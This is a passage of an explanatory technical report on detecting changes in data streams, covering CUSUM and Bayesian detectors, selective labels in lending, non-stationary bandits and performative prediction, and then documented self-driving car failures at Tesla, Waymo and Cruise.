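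p̃ = p + (1 − p)ρ

It then takes account of the new reading, where L is f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x):

new p = p̃L ÷ (p̃L + 1 − p̃)

Suppose p is 10% and ρ is 1%. A reading of 5.9°C raises the probability to about 33%, while a reading of 4.0°C lowers it to about 7%. An alarm threshold of 99% limits the probability of a false alarm to 1%, if the model is right.

Detecting a change uses the office robot's belief update with only two hidden states, "changed" and "unchanged", and two actions, "continue" and "sound the alarm". *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) treats it as a problem of decision-making under partial observation, with one penalty for a false alarm and another for each reading of delay, and shows that the optimal policy is always a single threshold on the belief. The lowest achievable expected penalty is a concave function of the belief, which implies that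 the beliefs at which it is best to sound the alarm form one unbroken range. That range includes certainty that a change has occurred, so it must run from certainty down to some cutoff.

The approximate delay is now |log α| ÷ (D + |log(1 − ρ)|), where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. The term |log(1 − ρ)| is the evidence that comes from the passage of time. With ρ at 1%, it adds only 0.01 nats per reading to the thermometer's 0.5. But if the sensor is nearly useless, this term dominates, and the rule raises an alarm after a roughly fixed time, almost regardless of the readings.

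Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the rule for a shift as large as the noise. When the probability of a false alarm was 12%, the average delay was 6.9 readings, while a refined version of the formula gave 10.3. When the probability was about six in a million, the average delay was 27.6 readings and the formula gave 30.2, so the formula is more accurate when false alarms are rare. In another example, the shift was a tenth of the noise, too small to see on a plot of the readings. With the threshold at 80%, the alarm came about 500 readings after the change.

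The monitor can also use the probability to decide when to take a reading. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version that skips readings while the probability of a change is low, which would suit a battery-powered sensor. For bell-curve readings and moderate false-alarm rates, it cut the number of readings by more than half and kept the delay within 10% of the original rule's.

### When the new distribution is unknown

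CUSUM needs to know f₁ to calculate its scores, but few owners know in advance how far a fault will raise the temperature. A CUSUM designed for a 1°C rise scores each reading as x − 4.5. If the true rise is 0.5°C, the average score is zero, and the total reaches the threshold only by chance wandering. If the rise is 0.25°C, the total tends to fall. The finer calculation gives these average delays, with 1°C of noise and 10,000 readings before a false alarm:

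| True rise | CUSUM designed for 1°C | CUSUM designed for the true rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5°C | 73 | 49 |
| 0.25°C | about 520 | about 150 |

One remedy is to design for the change that is hardest to detect among those that matter. An owner who only cares about rises of at least 0.5°C can use the scores for exactly 0.5°C, and any larger rise will push the total up faster. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) shows that this approach keeps CUSUM's simple running total, though it generally takes longer to detect a change than CUSUM with the true distributions. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) extends the approach to a monitor that can run only one of several tests at a time. The extended method achieves the smallest possible worst-case delay as false alarms become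 very rare, provided the hardest change to detect is known for each test.

After each reading, a monitor using the generalized likelihood ratio tries every possible starting time and size of change and picks the combination that best fits the data. Lorden proved that for a broad class of distributions, this monitor's detection delay approaches that of one that knows the new distribution. But the method has no simple running total, so the monitor has to keep re-examining old readings. Lai showed that it is enough to re-examine a carefully chosen window of recent ones.

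A method that needs less computation estimates the new distribution from the last few readings and uses the estimate in CUSUM. Estimation errors make the total climb more slowly. According to Halme and colleagues, the average gain per reading is D minus the divergence between the true new distribution and the estimated one. For a shift in the average, estimating from w readings taken after the change reduces this gain by 1/(2w) nats on average. With the better thermometer, an estimate from two readings loses half of the 0.5 nats, and one from sixteen loses only about 6%. With the noisier thermometer, an estimate from four readings loses all 0.125 nats, so the total doesn't climb on average. A longer window reduces the estimation error, but just after the change it contains mostly old readings.

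Halme and colleagues run windows of 2, 4, 8 and more readings together and give the most weight to those that have recently predicted best. Short windows can then get the most weight just after a change, and long ones later. In simulations with 5 and 100 data streams, a version that adjusts how quickly the weights shift detected changes sooner than separate detectors with the same windows at every false-alarm level. The proven delay is log γ ÷ D plus a term that grows more slowly than with any single window. The proof doesn't give the size of that term, so an owner can't use it to work out how many extra readings to expect. The proof also assumes independent readings and a known distribution before the change.

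That last assumption often fails for a newly installed monitor. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) generalizes CUSUM to cases where both distributions are unknown, using a window of pre-change readings. If the cold-store door is already open during that window, the monitor will learn the warm temperature as normal.

### Slow drifts and dependent readings

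The formula assumes a sudden jump, but ice on a fan or wear in a compressor builds up gradually. The first readings after a drift begins look almost the same as healthy ones. If the temperature rises by r degrees per reading, the evidence from the kth reading is (rk)² ÷ 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. After n readings, the total evidence is about r²n³ ÷ 6σ².

Tartakovsky and colleagues give a rule for tests between two hypotheses when the evidence grows as a power of time: set the accumulated evidence equal to the amount required and solve for n. Applied to this drift, it gives a rough delay of

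n ≈ (6σ² log γ ÷ r²)^(1/3)

With 1°C of noise and 10,000 readings before a false alarm, a drift of 0.1°C per reading takes about 18 readings to detect, during which the temperature rises 1.8°C. A drift of 0.01°C per reading takes about 82 readings, for a rise of 0.8°C, and a drift of 0.001°C takes about 380, for a rise of 0.4°C. Slower drifts therefore take longer to detect but are caught at a smaller total rise, assuming the monitor is given the rate of drift and keeps comparing readings against the original 4°C. A monitor that continually relearns its baseline loses this advantage.

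Dependent readings also carry less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a gust of warm air disturbs one reading, it probably disturbs the next one too. Lai's extension keeps the delay formula but replaces the divergence with the long-run average of the evidence each reading adds to all the earlier ones. Suppose half of each reading's error carries over to the next, on average, while the overall noise stays at 1°C. The evidence per reading then falls to a third, and the delay for the 1°C rise increases from 18 readings to about 55. If 90% carries over, the delay is about 350 readings.

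Ignoring the dependence is worse, because a run of similar errors looks like a change. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM set to give one false alarm per 10,000 independent readings would give one about every hundred readings if half of each error carried over to the next. Scores that account for the dependence avoid these extra false alarms, but Tartakovsky and colleagues note that CUSUM's simple running total generally fails for dependent data, which is why Lai used a sliding window here as well. The formula also assumes that the system's own actions don't alter the readings, but under feedback control they do.

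### A change that spreads across sensors

Using several sensors should shorten the delay. If the readings of L sensors with independent noise all change at once, each sensor adds its own D to the evidence at every time step, so the delay is about 1/L as long. The delay shrinks less when the change reaches the sensors at different times. For example, warm air from an open door reaches the nearest thermometer first, and the far shelves perhaps an hour later.

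Raghavan and Veeravalli (2008), in *Quickest Change Detection of a Markov Process Across a Sensor Array*, model a change that moves along a line of sensors, with a fixed chance of reaching the next sensor at each time step. The monitor tracks the probabilities of how many sensors the change has reached and sounds the alarm when the probability that it has reached none falls below a threshold. They prove that, under a condition on the divergence and the speed of spread, all L sensors contribute fully to detection speed as the permitted probability of a false alarm approaches zero.

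At realistic false-alarm levels, sensors that the change reaches later may add very little. In simulations with two sensors, when changes were rare and spread slowly, tightening the false-alarm limit to around 1 in 10,000 lengthened the delay almost as steeply as it did with one sensor. If both sensors had contributed fully, the delay would have grown only about half as steeply. The second sensor adds little because the first can detect the change before it spreads. For example, one good thermometer needs about 18 readings to detect a 1°C rise, so a second one that the warm air reaches after 60 readings can't speed up detection. When the change spread faster, with a 10% chance per time step, the method detected it at least four time steps sooner than simpler tests at a false-alarm probability of around 1 in 1,000.

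One of those simpler tests wrongly assumed that both sensors change together, and its disadvantage grew as the change spread more slowly. In the cold store, for example, until the warm air reaches the far thermometer, the near one contributes an average score of +0.5 and the far one −0.5. These cancel, so a CUSUM that adds them makes no progress on average. An owner who doesn't know how fast the air moves could run a separate CUSUM on each thermometer instead. Two monitors produce roughly twice as many false alarms, but raising both thresholds by log 2, about 0.7, offsets this and adds only about 1.4 readings to the delay.

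## How do a system's own decisions hide its mistakes?

The cold store's thermometers produce readings whatever the controller decides, but many systems receive data only about the options they choose. If such a system wrongly stops choosing an option, it also stops receiving the data that would reveal the mistake.

### Loans nobody made

A hypothetical lender gets 100 applications a month, 60 from salaried workers and 40 from couriers. It earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $500 on each default. In the data used to build its model, 90% of salaried workers repaid but only half of the couriers did, so the model approves salaried workers and rejects couriers. Then a new pay agreement makes couriers as likely to repay as salaried workers.

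| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried workers who repay | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Couriers who would repay | 20 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Applicants the model judges correctly | 74 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Profit if the lender approved the couriers | −$8,000 | +$1,600 |
| What the lender's records show | 60 loans, 54 repaid | 60 loans, 54 repaid |

The records are the same before and after the change, so no monitor that uses only those records can detect it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. The lender would soon notice if the salaried workers it approves stopped repaying, but its mistake about the couriers it rejects can last indefinitely.

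The same problem arises in bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed a court date or committed another crime, which is what risk-assessment tools are meant to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also cites research on lending, which found that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

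Selective labels can also suggest a change that never happened. Suppose loan officers approve ten couriers because they know something that isn't on the form, and nine repay. The recorded repayment rate for couriers is now 90%, although the rate for all couriers is still 50%. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that hidden labels can look like a concept shift in this way.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a small example that retraining doesn't necessarily help. Every loan applicant in the example would repay. A tenth of them have a feature x = 1, and the rest have x = −1. The model multiplies x by a number θ, which can't be negative, and approves anyone who scores zero or more. If the model could train on every applicant, the best θ would be zero, which approves them all. But any positive θ rejects everyone with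 x = −1, so the lender sees only the others repay. Retraining on those loans pushes θ to the largest value allowed. If that is 5, the model gives the rejected applicants a repayment probability below 1%, and further retraining never corrects it. The example is contrived, since this model can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's, but the mistake arises without any change in the world or errors in the records.

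### Options that improve unseen

The lender's problem is an example of a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. At each step, a system chooses one of several options with unknown average payoffs and learns only the payoff of the one it chose. Its regret is the total payoff it loses by not always choosing the option that was best at the time.

If payoffs never change, a good algorithm tries the poorer options less and less often, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices it makes. If payoffs can change, one of those neglected options can become the best without the system receiving any sign of it. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the less a policy explores, the longer it may keep choosing a poor option after a change.

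The difficulty comes mainly from options that improve while the system neglects them. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) shows that learning is no harder than with fixed payoffs if options can only lose value, and do so only when chosen. In that setting, a neglected option can't improve, and any decline affects payoffs that the system receives.

### The price of testing

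The usual remedy is forced exploration: choosing options that seem worse on a schedule, to check whether they have changed. This can be very slow. Detecting a 1°C rise took about 18 readings with the better thermometer, and a system that tests an option in 1% of its decisions needs about 1,800 decisions to collect that many.

The lender would wait even longer, about five years plus the time the loans take to fall due. By the same delay formula, it takes about 25 loans to detect a rise in couriers' repayment rate from 50% to 90%, and if the lender approves 1% of couriers at random, it makes one such loan every two and a half months.

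More frequent tests shorten the delay but cost more. Suppose each test of a poorer option loses one unit, and so does each decision that uses the old favorite after another option has overtaken it. If a change comes every M decisions and the system tests in a fraction a of them, its loss per change is about

aM + 18/a

If a system uses a fraction a of its decisions as tests, and changes come about once in M decisions, then for each change the tests add aM to the loss and the delay adds 18/a. The total is smallest when a = √(18/M), so the best testing rate is 1% if changes come about once in 180,000 decisions and 10% if they come about once in 1,800. Over T decisions with N changes, the smallest total loss is 2√(18NT).

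The same square root appears in the formal theory. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine an ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector and a testing schedule. After each alarm, the algorithm starts over and the tests become more frequent. For most of the bandit types they study, they prove that regret grows no faster than √(NT), apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. The proof requires changes large enough to detect and far enough apart for the detector to collect observations before and after each one. AdSwitch, a method from 2019, also schedules tests of poorer options. According to *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026), AdSwitch achieves the best possible rate without extra assumptions and without knowing the number of changes.

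A system that receives only totals must also choose its tests carefully. Suppose a shop promotes three products at a time and learns only their combined sales. If one product gains two sales and another loses two, a test that includes both shows no change. The shop therefore needs a set of combinations in which the gains and losses can't cancel every time. Testing every product at least once doesn't guarantee this.

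Gerogiannis and colleagues measured how many changes such tests catch. In simulations of 50,000 decisions, a detector that used only the scheduled tests caught an average of 5.1 of 9.3 changes when it tested the options in a fixed order, with an average delay of 1,624 decisions for the changes it caught. A schedule that favored options already showing signs of change caught 6.3, with an average delay of 1,030 decisions, but its regret was about the same. In runs of a million decisions, the second schedule reduced regret by 13%.

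Testing is harder when actions also determine which situations the system meets next, as in a Markov decision process. For example, even if the office robot can see its own position, it has to go to a distant room to detect a change there. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) proves that for any algorithm there is an environment in which its regret is at least of order √(SAH³NT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of episodes. The paper's method sets aside some episodes for detecting changes and takes random actions in them. When the number of states is finite, the method's regret matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors, provided that changes are far enough apart and the system can reach the states where they occur.

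The same work found an error in the proof behind MASTER, the leading earlier method. It also calculated that MASTER's detector would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes, or about 450,000 years at a million episodes a second, before it could raise an alarm.

### Policies that earn well but reveal little

A policy can make a change hard to detect even if it never abandons an option completely. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Minimizing Information Leakage of Abrupt Changes in Stochastic Systems*, give a formula for the average evidence in each step. For a system that keeps the same policy after the change, it is

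I = Σ μ(x, u) × D(P₁(x, u) ‖ P₀(x, u))

Here μ(x, u) is the share of steps after the change in which the system takes action u in state x, and D is the divergence between the action's results after the change and its results before. An action that the change doesn't affect adds nothing to I. If only one action reveals the change, giving 0.5 nats each time, and the policy takes it in 1% of steps, I is 0.005 nats and the delay formula again gives about 1,800 steps.

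Russo and Proutiere look for policies that make I small because they want to hide changes, for example to stop an eavesdropper from learning when someone enters an apartment. In one of their examples, the eavesdropper sees the system's state but not its actions. The control signal then hides the change best by cancelling as much of its effect as possible. A feedback controller does much the same thing to keep a system at its target, as the one in the acetone plant did.

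The policy that earns the most can be a poor one for noticing changes. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) simulates a warehouse that orders stock each period to meet random demand. Demand averages 2 units at first, then switches to a distribution in which much higher demand is common. In a 20-unit warehouse, the cheapest policy for the old demand provides 2.56 nats of information per period about the change, while the most informative policy provides 8.45. This is probably because the cheapest policy keeps little stock. Once the shelves are empty, the stock record reads zero whether customers wanted 8 units or 18.

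The proposed solution uses two thresholds. The warehouse follows the cheapest policy until the evidence of a change passes the lower threshold, then switches to the most informative orders. When the evidence passes the upper threshold, it adopts the best policy for the new demand. With a penalty of 200 for each unit of unmet demand, the total cost was 5,051, compared with 5,678 for keeping to the cheapest policy until the alarm and 4,229 when the change was known immediately. The two thresholds therefore removed about 43% of the extra cost of not knowing about the change immediately.

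*Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change* (Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli, 2022) found a much smaller problem in a version of the same simulation. Keeping to the cheapest policy until an alarm went off cost at most about 3.4% more than seeing the change directly. But the percentages exaggerate the disagreement between the two simulations. For a 10-unit warehouse with a penalty of 200, the extra cost was 470 in the 2022 simulation and 457 in the earlier one. The 2022 total was about seven times as large because it gave more weight to future costs, so a similar extra cost was a smaller share of it.

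The simulations covered only warehouses of 10 and 15 units. At 10 units, Banerjee and colleagues found that the cheapest policy already provided 1.42 of a possible 1.72 nats of information, so orders chosen to be more informative could add little. Special test actions are probably worth their cost only when the ordinary policy reveals far less than it could. Both simulations also assume that the controller knows what the new demand will look like.

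Sometimes a system's ordinary operation provides enough evidence to detect a change. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a regulator that, when working ideally, leaves only unpredictable noise in its output. A monitor can detect the changes the method covers by comparing the output with that noise level.

### Predictions that change what they predict

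The pay agreement would have made the couriers creditworthy whatever the lender did. Often, though, a prediction affects the outcome it describes, which researchers call performative prediction. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of a medical model whose warning prompts early treatment and so prevents the illness. Anyone scoring the model against outcomes would count that successful warning as a false alarm. A model retrained on those outcomes might then rate similar patients as low risk, so they might go untreated.

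A hypothetical app forecasts delays on a bridge. With no forecast, the delay is 30 minutes, but drivers avoid the bridge when they expect a delay, so each minute of forecast delay cuts the real delay by half a minute. If the app starts with a forecast of zero and then always forecasts the last delay it observed, the delays are 30, 15, 22.5 and 18.75 minutes, and they settle at 20. The forecast is then correct every day, but these accurate forecasts don't show that the delay would be 30 minutes without the app.

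In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down like this when εβ/γ is below one. Each round then shrinks the distance between the current model and the stable one to at most εβ/γ times its previous size. Here ε measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, β how strongly a change in the data affects the training signal, and γ how sharply the training error rises away from its minimum. For the bridge, with squared error, the factor is 0.5. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, it would be 1.5, and the forecasts would swing further from the stable value each time. Even when retraining settles, the stable model may be far from the best one.

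That theorem assumes that the system learns every outcome, but the lender doesn't. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated both problems together, starting from real credit-score data. In each round, good borrowers' scores rose and bad borrowers' scores fell, by an amount that depended on the model's predictions. Retraining only on approved applicants left the model further from the stable model than the researchers' method did. A technique that reused data from earlier rounds did almost no better than retraining only on approved applicants.

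The method assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. It uses past approvals to estimate a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then trains against the worst case in that range. By the end, the average range was only about 8 percentage points wide. However, a lender with a fixed cutoff can't learn from its approved loans how much repayment varies between similar applicants. The method estimates this from a small group of applicants approved at random, so the lender still needs to make some test loans.

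### When outputs become training data

In a self-confirming loop, a system's own guesses become the records used to train or check it. Suppose the cold store uses software to find spoiled crates. Of 1,000 crates in a month, 50 are spoiled, and the software flags 30 of the spoiled ones. Workers open only the flagged crates and record the rest as good. According to the records, the software found every spoiled crate, although it missed 20. If the owner retrains the software on those records, it will learn that crates like the missed ones are good.

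This differs from the lender's problem because the missing outcomes have been filled in and now look real. Filling them in can still be reasonable. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) combines real outcomes for accepted people with predicted outcomes for the rest, because comparing only accepted people can make two groups look equally qualified when they are not. But a prediction adds no new evidence about a rejected person, so a later check that treats it as a real outcome partly compares the model with its own predictions.

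There are good reasons to doubt that such loops usually get out of control. Perdomo's theorem shows that retraining settles if people react weakly enough and the system receives data on their outcomes. Many systems also get evidence that doesn't depend on their own decisions. Customers would complain about the 20 spoiled crates, and a rival that lent to the couriers might report their repayments to a credit bureau. The simulated lending market shows how a loop can arise, but its borrowers react according to a formula the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how strongly real borrowers react or how often lenders lack outside evidence.

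## What happens when a self-driving car misreads its conditions?

Self-driving car failures are among the best documented outside simulations, because US rules require companies to report many crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and to file a public notice with it when they recall software. These records sometimes contain enough detail to tell whether a car's sensors missed something, its software misinterpreted the sensor data, or the car recognized the danger and still chose the wrong action. A better camera would not fix the last kind of failure, such as when a car detects a flooded road and drives into it.

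### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is too poor. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether this system fails in glare, fog and airborne dust.

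The investigation began with four crashes and covered nine by March 2026, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

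An alert that comes just before impact does little to help the driver. Someone traveling at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 345 feet to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.6 seconds at that speed. If the alert comes one second before the car reaches a stationary vehicle, the driver won't have touched the brake before the crash. People who have been letting the car drive may well take longer than 1.5 seconds to react.

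A self-driving car can easily miss both the vehicle ahead and the poor visibility, because it uses the same cameras to detect both. Software can still look for some signs of poor visibility, such as the washed-out patch that direct sun usually leaves in the image. Thin fog is probably harder to detect, since a hazy road with a hidden car can look much like an empty one. NHTSA is trying to establish, among other things, how much of the problem lies in the images and how much in the software that reads them. It has asked Tesla to list the reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognize.

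Tesla started work on an updated detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The crash had happened seven months earlier, in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That is a weak result, since affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and Tesla apparently did not claim even a possible effect on the other six.

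There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told investigators that limits in its internal data and labeling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analyzing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Some cars did not detect that their cameras were impaired, and Tesla's records also did not reliably show which crashes to examine.

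In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. The document closing the preliminary evaluation lists about 2.4 million vehicles. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the American site Electrek. The report describes an engineering analysis as the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

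### What NHTSA wants to know about the alarm

On July 2, 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several cover the quantities that determine how good any monitor is. Tesla has to provide the thresholds at which its detectors trigger and counts of their correct alarms, false alarms, missed detections and cases where they correctly gave no alarm. It also has to report how long the system takes to recognize an obscurity after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue the alert.

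Another request covers updates since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. NHTSA asks whether those changes affected how often the system missed real problems. Drivers will soon complain if their cars brake whenever the sun is low, so manufacturers face commercial pressure to make the detector less sensitive. The letter doesn't establish that Tesla did this and missed more real problems as a result, but NHTSA asks for the figures that would settle the question.

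A 2024 update also turned the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking elsewhere could more easily miss the new warning, though the change would not affect whether the software detects glare. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers. The agency is also seeking everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

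Tesla's public position is more optimistic than its analysis of the nine crashes. On an April 2025 earnings call, it said a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when that update had gone out or which cars had it. The July letter quotes Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he wrote in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. However, Tesla states in a footnote on its website that the driver must actively supervise and that FSD does not make the car autonomous.

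Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, and it could ask the agency to keep parts of them confidential. Redactions already limit what the public can learn from federal crash records. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November on these redactions and on additional deaths that appear in NHTSA filings.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

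Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with no human driver to catch a mistake. In spring 2026 its cars entered closed freeway work zones at least 13 times. Waymo described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the amended filing for its June recall of 3,871 cars.

Six of the entries happened in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. Waymo wrote that these cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed these to the cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

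That "and/or" leaves two different failures open. A car may have misread the road by not recognizing the cones as a closure, or it may have recognized the closure but prioritized badly, for example by ranking a merging truck as the greater danger. Some of the seven cars may have made one mistake and some the other. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, which fits a car struggling with competing hazards but doesn't show whether it had recognized the closure.

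The Phoenix description is clearer, but it also doesn't cover what the sensors captured. A failure to recognize a sign could mean that the sign was absent from the camera images, was there but too small or obscured to read, or was legible but misclassified, and the filing doesn't establish which.

Other Waymo recalls help separate perception from action. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo's filing for the May 2026 flood recall, describes an empty car that detected possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road and continued at reduced speed. This is the clearest case of a system that had the relevant information but acted wrongly on it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, for an earlier school-bus recall, describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

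| Event | Did the software recognize the hazard? | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | No | Drove past the signs |
| Bay Area lane closures, May 2026 | Unclear | Drove between the cones |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes, as possibly impassable | Slowed and continued |
| School bus, September 2025 | At least the bus, since the car slowed for it | Left before the stop arm retracted |

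Waymo's June repair addressed both explanations for the work-zone entries. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better and rank them above other freeway hazards. It was also meant to slow the car when it detected that it might already be inside one. This gives the car a chance to recognize its own mistake, because a car that misses the sign at the ramp can still detect cones, machinery and workers a few hundred yards later. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and let remote staff help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on June 25, and all its driverless cars had the new software by June 29.

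### The entries resume in the autumn

The problem continued after the repair. Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates one group of three entries, on US Route 101, to November 5, which would put them among the first eight. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

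California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. On November 19 it filed another recall, covering 4,488 cars. The recall had no final remedy by the end of the month, and the cars are staying off freeways for now.

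The public explanation for the autumn events is less detailed than for the spring ones. Waymo attributed them to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This explanation doesn't include what the cars detected, so it is unclear whether the June changes failed to improve recognition, failed to fix the priorities, or worked for the types of closure involved in the spring events but not for a different type.

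The counts also don't show whether the repair helped. There were 13 entries in a little over five weeks in the spring and 11 in about six weeks in the autumn, but comparing the two periods would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they met in each. The entries also came in clusters, with five on one day, seven on another and three on a third. The cars run essentially the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next car to arrive is likely to misread it too. Seven entries on one day are therefore much weaker evidence about how often the software fails than seven entries at unrelated sites would be, just as repeated readings from a thermometer that has drifted add little information because they share the same error.

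Clustering has one advantage, which is that a company can spot a pattern across its fleet that no single car can. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries on April 20, nine days after the first and one day after the next five. In May it met the day after the seven Bay Area entries and restricted freeway driving again. A response that fast can stop a run of similar errors within a day or so, but it couldn't help the cars that had already entered.

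A self-driving car can lose information it once had. Waymo's second November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's hand signals until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A signal to stay stopped still applies when a truck passes in front of the officer, so the car has to remember the signal even when its latest image doesn't show it. Waymo finished updating its software to address this problem on November 6.

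### The Cruise car that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and Cruise published the findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the car's frontal collision as a side collision. The car therefore followed its rule for side collisions and tried to pull out of traffic, which is sensible when another vehicle has clipped the door. If the software had classified the collision correctly, the car would have stayed where it was.

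The car had some evidence against that belief. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs as the car first came to a halt, but it did not classify them as part of a person or track them. The office robot with the dead motor had no such evidence, because its observations were exactly what a working motor would have produced. With the same images and better software, the Cruise car could have stayed still. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

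Acting on a wrong belief also made it much more harmful in this case. Confusing a side collision with a frontal one had no further consequences while the car stood still, but it caused a second set of injuries once the car used that classification to choose its next movement. A car that could not tell what it had hit would have been safer staying put for a few seconds, although the right response to such doubt also depends on the surrounding traffic.

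Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a collision like this one. In its recall filing, the company estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the higher rate, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision, and at the lower rate about 300 million. Road testing is therefore a poor way to find this type of error before it hurts someone. Staged tests with dummies low to the ground could find it much sooner, if someone has thought of the scenario.

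### Incidents beside the crash record

Waymo, at least, has a good overall safety record despite these failures. According to Rivers, the company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The comparison depends on how closely the human drivers' roads match the ones the cars use, but a 95% gap leaves a lot of room for error in the matching.

The work-zone entries still matter, even though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn events. Such events would add nothing to a count of injury crashes, however many there were. They are closer to near misses, and the danger falls mainly on construction workers standing in lanes they believe to be closed.

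An average over all miles can also hide a bad result in a rare setting. Suppose one mile in a thousand runs through a freeway work zone, and human drivers have the same serious-crash rate everywhere. If a robotaxi had 95% fewer serious crashes per mile than people on ordinary roads but ten times as many in work zones, it would still have 94% fewer overall. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator could accept Waymo's crash record in full and still ban its cars from freeways.

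The reported incidents prove that certain failures happen, and the better-documented ones reveal something about the cause. The autumn incidents also prove that the June repair was incomplete. But a list of incidents doesn't show that the cars are dangerous overall, or how often one fails when it meets a closure, because a car that correctly stays out of a closed lane doesn't generate a report. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and Waymo's recall filings give no human rate for comparison.

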